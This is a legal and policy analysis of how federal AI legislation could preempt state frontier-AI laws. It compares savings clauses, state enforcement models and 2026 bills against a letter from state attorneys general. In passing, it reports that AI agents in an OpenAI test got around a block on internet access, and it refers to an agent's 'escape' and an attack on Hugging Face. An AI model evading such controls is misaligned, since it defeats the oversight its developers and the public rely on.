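The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides state law when the two conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides the Supreme Court's preemption cases into those where Congress expressly displaced state law and those where the Court inferred that Congress had.

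The first kind is **express preemption**. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that this wording displaced some of California's rules, even though a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both sets.

**Field preemption** occurs when federal regulation is so complete, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left states no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is such a field, so states can't regulate it even with stricter rules. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the waste, because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic rather than safety-related.

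**Conflict preemption** has two forms. In one, nobody can obey both the federal and the state law. The Court's example is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. In the other, a company could obey both, but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is the leading example. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Court threw out a lawsuit claiming that Honda should have installed an airbag, because requiring airbags would have taken that choice away.

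### Why silence leaves state laws exposed

Suppose Congress requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, New York still requires reports within 72 hours, and the federal act doesn't mention state law. A developer challenging the shorter deadline couldn't argue impossibility, because a report within 72 hours satisfies both laws. Field preemption would also be hard to argue, since the Supreme Court has refused to infer it merely from detailed federal rules. If the act created a federal licence, though, a lawyer might compare frontier AI with nuclear power.

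The obstacle argument is the main threat to New York's deadline. If the federal agency had explained that it chose 15 days so that engineers could contain an incident before writing it up, the developer would cite *Geier* and argue that New York's deadline defeats that purpose. New York would cite *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), in which the Court allowed a lawsuit over seat belts because giving carmakers a choice had not been a significant aim of the regulation. A state law's survival could therefore depend on a few sentences explaining an agency's reasons.

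An AI act that touches foreign policy adds to the risk that courts will find state laws displaced. Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal sanctions displaced the state's law, partly because it weakened the president's ability to adjust the pressure on Burma and to speak for the United States. If Congress told the president to negotiate limits on AI training, as the attorneys general want, a developer could argue that a state's own limits weakened the president's position in a similar way.

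States would have some help in court. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not intend to displace the states' traditional powers, though the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for abandoning obstacle preemption based on Congress's broad purposes, but theirs was still a minority view in 2023. New York might well win eventually, but it could spend years in litigation while a court order kept it from enforcing the deadline.

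### A savings clause that would hold

The usual remedy is a savings clause, but its effect depends heavily on its exact words (Duke University, 2022). The car safety act in *Geier* had such a clause, under which complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability at common law (law made through judges' decisions). The Court relied on the clause to read the act's express preemption clause narrowly, but still held the lawsuit preempted because it was an obstacle to federal objectives.

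A clause that answers *Geier* needs several parts. One possible wording is:

1. Nothing in this Act preempts any law of a state or its political subdivisions, including its common law.
2. A state requirement is not inconsistent with this Act, or an obstacle to its purposes, because it is stricter, sets a shorter deadline or adds a duty.
3. Compliance with this Act does not relieve anyone of liability under state law.
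4. No agency may use its powers under this Act to preempt state law.

The second sentence matters most, because it deals with the argument that defeated the plaintiff in *Geier*. It has precedents such as the federal law on electronic payments, under which a state law is not "inconsistent" if it gives consumers greater protection. The mention of common law in the first sentence covers lawsuits that don't rest on a statute, such as public nuisance claims. The fourth sentence would prevent a repeat of the Federal Communications Commission's 2025 inquiry into overriding state AI laws.

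Federal and state requirements could still contradict each other. A federal agency might order a developer to keep an unrepaired software flaw secret while a state law required the developer to publish it. A bill's sponsor could add an exception for cases where nobody can obey both requirements. The attorneys general's demand, if read literally, allows no exceptions, but few signers seem likely to reject a bill over this one.

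### Four drafts, one deadline

The choices become clearer with the 72-hour state rule and the 15-day federal rule under four different clauses.

| Draft | The state's 72-hour deadline | Other state duties, such as annual audits | Lawsuits under general state laws | Is the demand against preemption met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | Displaced | Displaced if the ceiling covers their subject | Depends on the wording | No |
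| Three-year freeze | Suspended, then back in force | Suspended if the freeze covers their subject | Survive if exempted | No |
| Federal floor | Survives | Survive if states may add duties as well as tighten them | Survive if the clause covers them | Probably |
| Full savings clause | Survives | Survive | Survive | Yes |

Under a ceiling worded like the meat inspection act, New York would lose its deadline even though companies could easily meet both it and the federal one. The state could keep a 15-day rule that matched the federal rule, and probably attach its own remedies, because the Supreme Court has read similar clauses to allow parallel state rules. Unless the context suggests otherwise, a ban on state "requirements" also covers common law duties, but the Court read a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety to leave those duties in place. A sponsor who wants to preserve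 the lawsuits against OpenAI should therefore include a clause that explicitly protects them.

**A freeze** suspends state laws for a fixed period. The three-year ban in the Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, covers state rules aimed at developing AI models but not general laws or rules on how people use finished systems, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The drafter also has to decide whether states can sue after the freeze over violations that occurred during it. If a developer misses a reporting deadline in the second year, New York might be able to sue in the fourth under a clause that only stops states from *enforcing* their laws, but probably not under one that deprives those laws of effect.

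**A floor** lets states be stricter, so the 72-hour rule survives. A state deadline of 30 days would stop mattering, because companies would have to report within 15 days anyway. But a developer could argue that a 72-hour rule isn't stricter because it protects people less, since it produces hasty reports and takes engineers away from the emergency. The text should therefore define "stricter" to include a shorter deadline, a wider definition or an extra duty.

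The floor meets the demand in practice but not quite literally, since it could displace a state law that gave developers immunity. Only the full savings clause leaves every state law in place. It is also the least attractive draft to anyone who wants a federal law mainly to have one set of rules.

### The case for one national rule

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws through the courts, but Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) warns that the administration's legal theories may face significant obstacles. The administration has therefore asked Congress to act. A four-page White House framework from March 2026 calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones", as quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the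 laws the White House wants Congress to preempt include those regulating AI development, the subject of the September letter.

AI companies want something similar. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) named OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those asking for national standards. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), sent to Congress by advocacy groups, is probably the fullest short statement of the case for preemption. It asked for temporary preemption while Congress works out a lasting framework.

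The most common objection to differing state rules is cost. The coalition argued that they make compliance more expensive and leave consumers with higher prices and fewer choices, but its letter gives no figures. The best-known estimate for a comparable patchwork is from 2022, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with donors in the technology industry, calculated that fifty separate state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years outside their home states. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the three frontier laws, which share most of their wording and apply to very few companies.

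The attorneys general have not supplied figures either. In their May 2025 letter, quoted by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, they replied that state rules had "been developed over years" with "extensive stakeholder input", including from industry. This suggests that companies had a say in the rules, but not that complying with them is cheap. Congress could get better evidence by asking developers what they have spent complying with California's SB 53 since January 2026.

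Calling the state rules "discordant" overstates the conflict among the three frontier laws, because a developer can obey all of them and mostly faces duplicated paperwork. The attorneys general also defend the differences between state laws. In November 2025, according to Kelley Drye's summary of their letter, they argued that new technology needs a rapid response and that states serve as "laboratories of democracy". The laboratory argument works better for rules on deepfakes or rent-setting software than for rules on training. If a developer changes how it trains a model to satisfy California, people in Texas get the changed model too, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. States can still test procedures, and Congress will learn from Illinois's audits what an audit costs and whether it finds anything.

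Small firms are the coalition's most sympathetic example. It argued that large companies can absorb the cost of broad and vague state laws but start-ups can't, which leaves consumers with fewer competitors to choose from. The frontier laws largely avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers. But a small business that screens job applicants with software may have to comply with state laws on the *use* of AI. The argument therefore supports changing some state laws much better than preempting the ones that cover OpenAI and Anthropic.

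The argument from interstate commerce is the hardest for the states to answer. AI models cross state borders, and the coalition objected that a few states could set the rules for the whole country, which it said undermines democratic accountability. A voter in Ohio, for example, has no say in electing California's legislature. The attorneys general can reply that the Constitution permits much state regulation with effects elsewhere, and that every state may protect its own residents. Both points are right, but they don't fix the lack of representation. A federal floor doesn't fix it either, because the strictest large state would still set the standard in practice. The best answer is that Congress, where Ohio is represented, can choose to let states have this influence, and can later override a particular state rule if it proves harmful.

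The coalition wanted preemption first and the national framework afterwards, with existing general laws still in force. In May 2025 the attorneys general had objected to this gap between preemption and a framework. The Congressional Research Service cites the legal scholar Roderick Hills, who argued in 2007 that state regulation is valuable less because states regulate well than because it makes Congress a more honest regulator. On this view, a freeze on state laws would remove the pressure that might produce a federal law, since companies content with the freeze could lobby to extend it. BSA (2026), a trade group for software companies, is closer to the states on this point, although it too favours preemption. It wants Congress to preempt state laws with precision, in areas where it can enact a strong national approach.

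### Phil Weiser's conditional yes

Phil Weiser of Colorado accepts more of this case than the joint letters do. In late 2025, while the president's executive order on state AI laws was still a draft, he told congressional leaders that it would be appropriate for federal law to preempt state regulation if the federal framework was "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. He wrote that the best framework would preempt state regulation "in most areas".

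Weiser also conceded that state laws could create a "patchwork quilt" of obligations. He gave Colorado's own law as an example because it imposes costs on those who use AI in hiring, and he had asked the state's legislators to revise it. But he thought states should improve bad laws, not be barred from passing any AI laws, and he called the proposed funding threats against Colorado unlawful.

Weiser was equally concerned that preemption could turn into immunity. In lawsuits over children's mental health, social media companies have defended themselves with Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Weiser objected that Congress had adopted it at a very different time and for very different purposes. Companies could later use a vague AI preemption clause in ways Congress didn't intend either, which is a good reason to list the state laws it displaces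 rather than describe them in general terms.

Colorado then signed the September 2026 letter, which rules out preemption. Taken literally, the two positions conflict. A bill with strict federal testing, full state enforcement and a ceiling on state frontier laws could satisfy Weiser's letter but would not satisfy the coalition's.

The two letters can be reconciled in a few ways. Weiser may see his own letter as describing the ideal law, and the joint letter as what to ask for until such a law exists. His examples were also mostly about chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, so he may see the training of frontier models as one of the areas where states should keep their powers. Or he may have changed his mind after the attack on Hugging Face. His other signatures don't show which explanation is right. Colorado joined the December 2025 letter opposing preemption by the communications regulator,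 according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, but someone could accept preemption by Congress in exchange for strong standards and still oppose it by an agency that offers none.

A sponsor could reasonably ask the signers whether the sixth demand is as absolute as it sounds, but shouldn't count on Weiser to lead them to a compromise. Colorado limits its attorneys general to two terms, and his second ends in January 2027.

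Congress has previously made the bargain he describes. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 overrode most state laws on junk email but let state attorneys general enforce the federal one. It displaced a stricter California law that was about to take effect. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would likewise preempt state rules on catastrophic risk while letting attorneys general sue developers over harm from their systems, according to the National Law Review.

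In a footnote to his letter, Weiser cites a different model, repeating his 2019 call for a federal privacy law that would give attorneys general enforcement powers "like the Dodd-Frank law", the 2010 financial reform act. Dodd-Frank gave states those powers and, for most consumer finance, also let them keep their own more protective laws. Congress can therefore allow state enforcement without making states give up their laws in exchange.

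### Letting states enforce the federal law

Congress has to write state enforcement into the act, because a state attorney general has no general right to sue under a federal statute. Drafters can work from two tested versions of such a clause, one in Dodd-Frank and one in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which limits what information websites may collect from children under 13.

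| | COPPA (1998) | Dodd-Frank (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Federal Trade Commission | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Notice before suing | Written notice and a copy of the complaint, or at filing if earlier notice isn't feasible | Written notice and a copy of the complaint, or immediately after filing if earlier notice isn't practicable |
| What the agency may do | Join the case, be heard and appeal | Join the case, move it to federal court, be heard and appeal |
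| If the agency has already sued | States can't sue the same defendant over the same violation while that case is pending | No such bar |
| Where states may sue | Federal court | Federal or state court |
| Remedies | Court orders, damages, restitution and other appropriate relief | Refunds, damages, limits on the company's activities and daily penalties |
| Effect on state law | Overrides inconsistent state liability | Keeps state laws that give consumers more protection |

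Neither act requires a state to ask permission. A duty to notify the federal agency is probably compatible with "full authority", since it takes the state little effort and lets the agency point out a mistake or join the case. The arrangement can work well. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims that they had collected children's data illegally, of which $136 million went to the Federal Trade Commission and $34 million to New York.

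COPPA's bar on state suits while a federal case is pending is harder to reconcile with the demand. It spares companies from defending the same claim twice, but a federal agency that filed a narrow or half-hearted case could keep every state waiting. Dodd-Frank gives states more independence, and a recent case shows why they want it. In early 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped its lawsuit against Capital One over savings accounts, and Letitia James sued the bank a few months later. A compromise would let states join a pending federal case and bring their own if the agency drops it.

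A state's power to enforce an AI act is useful only if the act provides the right remedies. COPPA's list of remedies for states doesn't mention civil penalties. Damages and restitution suit a consumer protection act, but after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, a state might have few residents with losses to recover. An AI act should let states seek civil penalties and, more importantly, ask a court to stop a dangerous test. Dodd-Frank originally set penalties of up to $1 million a day for knowing violations, which would matter far more to a large developer than a single fine of that size. If a state can also sue under its own law, the court should take into account what the company has already paid for the same violation, such as a late report.

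The Illinois Attorney General wrote that "state officials" would hold these powers, while the Minnesota Attorney General wrote "state AGs". The broader phrase could include New York's new AI office or California's Office of Emergency Services, so the bill should name the officials it means. Like COPPA, it should also preserve their power under state law to demand documents. It should give them access to the federal agency's reports, with protection for classified material, because attorneys general who can't see the test results would have much less than full authority even if they can sue.

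The usual objection is that enforcement by fifty attorneys general would recreate the patchwork of state rules. One judge might decide that an agent's escape was a reportable incident and another that it was not, and a developer would face two readings of the same federal law until a higher court resolved the conflict. Allowing suits only in federal court would reduce the problem, because appeals would go to a dozen or so regional courts instead of fifty state systems. Congress could go further and send all appeals to one court, though smaller states might dislike litigating far from home.

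Clear definitions would prevent more of these disagreements than any rule about courts. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so guidance from the testing agency would not bind judges. Congress should expressly authorise the agency to define terms such as "incident" by regulation, and require states that sue under the federal act to use those definitions. States could still apply wider definitions under their own laws if the savings clause protects those laws.

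## Comparing the bills in Congress with the letter

By early December 2026, none of the main proposals in Washington met all seven of the attorneys general's demands. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, has the most detailed rules on evaluation and incident reports, but it would stop states from adding their own. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, announced in November, want minimum federal standards that states could exceed, but they have not yet published the bill's text.

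### The proposals

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists the framework's seven headings, which include protecting children, preventing censorship and preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws. None concerns safety testing or incidents.

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covers frontier models, workforce training, fraud and data centres. On July 21 they announced a shorter bill based on its safety provisions, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred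 the bill to two committees on July 23 and lists no further action by September.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

On November 19, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The same day, Trahan reportedly proposed a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stronger laws.

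In the table, "promised" means the sponsors have announced a feature but have not published the clause. "Unconfirmed" means a reader should check the proposal's wording before giving it a mark.

| Proposal (2026) | Testing oversight | Incident response | Safety leaders | International cooperation | Competition safeguards | No preemption | State enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
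| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Partly met | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not met | Unconfirmed |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Not yet written (promised) | Not yet written (promised) | Not yet written | Not yet written | Not yet written | Not yet written (promised) | Not yet written |
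| Trahan's reported revision (November) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Reportedly met | Unconfirmed |

The June draft has more partial marks than July's FRONTIER Act mainly because it covers more subjects. The FRONTIER Act is the better starting point for legislation on testing and incidents.

### Testing oversight

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and write rules for licensing independent evaluators. The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed evaluator, which could see unredacted records and question staff. The evaluator would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Its work would also cover models the company uses only in-house.

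This is real federal oversight, and it includes a useful incentive. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But several features fall short of what the attorneys general want:

- **Benchmarks.** Each evaluator proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. The Under Secretary has to approve them, but two companies could still face different tests.
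- **Experts.** The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who needs no particular qualifications. Expert panels only advise on licences.
- **Choice of evaluator.** The developer chooses and pays its own evaluator.
- **The standard.** An evaluator judges whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that predicts enormous medical benefits could use them to justify an enormous risk.

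The coverage rules are also weak. The duty to hire an evaluator applies only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A start-up that raised $20 billion from investors but had no revenue would be exempt, however dangerous its models. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds and the one for computing power, but not lower them. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, the law would therefore cover fewer of those models.

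The new office may also struggle to do its job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill authorises no appropriation, gives the office no special hiring powers and lets it charge only very limited fees. The June draft relied on the existing federal testing centre, which the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes as the lead administrator. That centre is also short of money, but it already has staff and agreements with developers.

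Anthropic's draft gets the same mark, though its scheme is weaker. Its evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a model blocked.

### Incidents

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident is better than the one in the California and New York laws because it includes "loss of control" of a frontier model and unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. The bill uses New York's 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief test. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

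Under this definition, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by July 23 at the latest. The May activity is less clear. Agents had got around a block on internet access, which sounds like a loss of control. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled the model because it could switch off the test at any time. OpenAI couldn't make that argument if the bill listed observable events instead.

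The bill does much less to meet the demand for a government-led response with public findings. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment by a licensed evaluator, but only at the largest developers. The bill gives the office no subpoena power. As in California and New York, incident reports stay confidential and the annual summary is anonymised. The summary goes to Congress and the president, starting in January 2028.

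### Leaders, other countries and competition

Rating the FRONTIER Act as partly meeting the letter's demand on safety leaders is generous. The bill's annual audit has to assess whether a company has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety framework, but the bill doesn't protect those staff from dismissal or limit bonuses tied to sales. The partial rating reflects the power it gives people outside the company to act. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend training, release or internal use of the model.

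Under these emergency powers, a provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days with renewals. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the Secretary would first need to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the state laws. Officials probably would not have made that finding about OpenAI's tests in early July, even with full knowledge of the message board.

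Critics disagree about how badly the FRONTIER Act treats whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies the more serious problem, that the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for using its confidential channel for incident reports. The June draft included this protection for the whole industry, and a sponsor could restore it without changing the rest of the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting violations, but the channel is open to any "member of the public", which includes employees.

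Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft covers international standards, so the draft counts as partly meeting the letter's fourth demand, on international cooperation. On a strict reading, it would not meet the demand, because common standards neither slow development nor prevent superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act only calls for developers to explain how they use international best practices. Its emergency orders could stop one dangerous model, but they are not designed to control how fast the industry develops AI.

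The June draft's mark on competition is also debatable. The draft would extend a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). That law doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, so it allows cooperation while limiting collusion, as the attorneys general seem to want. But it covers only cybersecurity, and an agreement to delay a model would need broader protection. The FRONTIER Act spares smaller companies its most expensive duties, which may help competition but doesn't address collusion among the largest companies.

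### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

Rep. Lori Trahan's office presented the FRONTIER Act as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (*Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas concerning catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

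The word "new" could decide what happens to existing state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would survive if it means obligations that states create after Congress passes the Act, but would lose most of their contents if it means obligations beyond those in the federal Act. The sponsors intended the second result. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three laws as the clause's targets. A court might give that summary some weight, but judges start with the text, and states could reasonably argue that an obligation in force since January 2026 isn't new.

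| State rule | If "new" means later than the Act | If "new" means beyond the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Survive | Displaced where they go further |
| Annual audits in Illinois | Survive | Displaced where they go further |
| Incident reports to state offices | Survive | Probably displaced |
| Registration in New York and Illinois | Survives | Probably displaced |
| Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois | Survives | Probably survives, because it is outside the three areas |
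| General bans on deceptive practices | Survive | Survive |

The second reading would also leave a gap in protection. The bar on state rules has no delayed start, while the federal reporting channel could take 180 days to open and developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. California could lose its incident reports months before the federal ones began. One of the supporters quoted by Capitol Releases, an archive of lawmakers' press releases, welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The attorneys general had made much the same objection to the moratorium in May 2025.

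The bill expressly protects general state laws, rules on how people use AI, laws protecting minors and rules for a state's own use of AI. The lawsuits against OpenAI should therefore continue, but the company would have a new argument about remedies because the protection covers general laws and orders "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". If a California judge ordered OpenAI to publish its test results, the company could object that the order targets a developer and imposes a new duty to disclose. California would reply that it was enforcing a general law. Adding a sentence to the bill that protects court orders made under general laws would avoid this dispute.

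Oddly, Section 9 would also stop a state from requiring a company to report that it had lost control of a model, but not from limiting how the company trains the model, because training limits are not among the three areas. A company challenging such a limit would have to argue that the limit obstructs the federal scheme, and would probably cite the Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers. The bill has no savings clause that would counter that argument.

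The part on evaluators also displaces state law. Someone harmed when a catastrophic risk materialised could not sue a licensed evaluator under state law. They could bring only a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might persuade more organisations to become evaluators. But revising only section 9 would leave the immunity in place, and so would not fully meet the attorneys general's demand.

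For the same reason, the mark for Trahan's reported revision is provisional. A sponsor should check whether the revision removes the bar in section 9 or only adds an exception, whether "stronger" includes shorter deadlines and wider definitions, and how the revision treats the immunity.

### How the other proposals treat state laws

The June draft's three-year freeze on state rules about developing AI models would have overridden more state law than the FRONTIER Act, but for a shorter time. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the overridden laws could include the three frontier laws. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office also listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act would probably spare that law, which isn't about catastrophic risk, but the Act's preemption has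 no expiry date.

The best defence of the FRONTIER Act's ceiling is that its federal rules are stricter than the state rules they would replace. The Act defines incidents more broadly, its penalties can reach $1 million a day for a violation, and its evaluators would judge whether safety measures are adequate, which Illinois's auditors mostly do not. Residents of the 47 other states would also gain protections. But a later Under Secretary could weaken the federal rules or fail to enforce them, and the states could not then replace them.

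Other critics had already rejected a similar bargain. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall. That judgment predates the narrower FRONTIER Act, so a sponsor should not quote it against the later bill.

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the mark could change.

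The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take the opposite approach. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy, the Republican, welcomed the fact that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Almost no Republican attorneys general signed the September letter, but Maloy's support suggests that a sponsor can still win Republican votes for federal safety rules by presenting state power as part of the bill.

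Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the attorneys general can propose a savings clause and a definition of "stronger".

### State enforcement

Although the FRONTIER Act has a preemption clause, it would let state attorneys general who opt in receive incident reports and sue in their own name for civil penalties and court orders. The civil penalties go further than COPPA, the children's privacy law that Trahan's office cites as a model for the June draft. The office argues that shared enforcement prevents the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure".

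The mark is still only "partly met" because the US attorney general could take over enforcement from the states. A state could not sue a developer over a violation already at issue in a federal case, and if the federal case came later, the state's case would be put on hold. The state could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. That would protect states if federal officials abandoned their lawsuit, but perhaps not if they settled it cheaply.

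This limit contains a drafting mistake in section 4, which covers frameworks and incident reports. The section bars state lawsuits while the US attorney general has a case "under subparagraph (A)", but subparagraph (A) authorises lawsuits by states, and the federal power to sue is in a different paragraph. A state could therefore argue that the bar never applies. The matching clause in section 5, on evaluators, has the correct reference, so a court might treat the error as a slip, but Congress should correct it either way.

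States could not enforce an emergency order, and it is unclear how much evidence they would see. Under one clause they may receive evaluators' reports, but under another they would get redacted copies. Only the Under Secretary and the US attorney general may demand the unredacted versions and supporting material. A bill that gave states "full authority" would let them see whatever they need to prove a violation, except perhaps classified information.

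The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties, but its sponsors' announcement doesn't explain who could sue for them. The attorneys general should ask about this before the sponsors finish the bill's text.

### Reactions and the mood in September

It is unclear whether any of the four congressional leaders or the White House answered the letter. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act don't mention the attorneys general in their announcement. Beyer credits "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts. Jacobs, like the attorneys general, warns about "unchecked AI" and risks to critical infrastructure and national security, but these phrases are too general to show where she got them.

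The order of events doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's mind on preemption either. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that progressives in Trahan's home state had already objected to the draft's freeze on state laws in June. If she did revise the FRONTIER Act in November, she did so after hearing the same complaint from several sources for five months, and just after Democrats had won an election.

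A week before the attorneys general published their letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators for much the same thing. In a letter dated September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups called for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations and a strong federal floor that states could exceed. The signers, who included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. The attorneys general also made demands that the groups had not, including international cooperation and the power to enforce federal rules.

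Resignations at the AI companies also alarmed Congress that month. The researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and warned that the industry was rushing to build AI that can improve itself and might destroy humanity. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona then asked the Senate's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. With so many warnings at once, the effect of any single letter would be hard to isolate, even if a lawmaker had cited it.

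### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on January 3, 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Hakeem Jeffries, one of the letter's four addressees, is set to become Speaker of the House. Chuck Schumer, another addressee, faces a challenge from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland for Senate majority leader.

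AI has become an issue in that contest. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates that the next leader should have a "day-one plan" for AI regulation. In the letter (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026), he asked for independent evaluation, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. That suggestion is closer to the attorneys general's demand on superintelligence than anything in the FRONTIER Act. He did not mention state laws.

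Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee on AI, as Gallego had in September. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee. He would also advance bipartisan bills that require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026).

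A special committee could build expertise that the regular committees lack. It could also delay legislation if members waited for its findings, or if it competed with the committees that already handle commerce and technology. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 when he conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private. Public hearings would suit the attorneys general better, since they asked for transparent findings.

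The party that controls Congress can also subpoena AI companies. A committee could demand the incident records that OpenAI allegedly withheld from California, which would give drafters better evidence than company blog posts. But lawmakers have other priorities. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The headline of *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) suggests that the party hopes to address AI's harms as well as investigate Nvidia.

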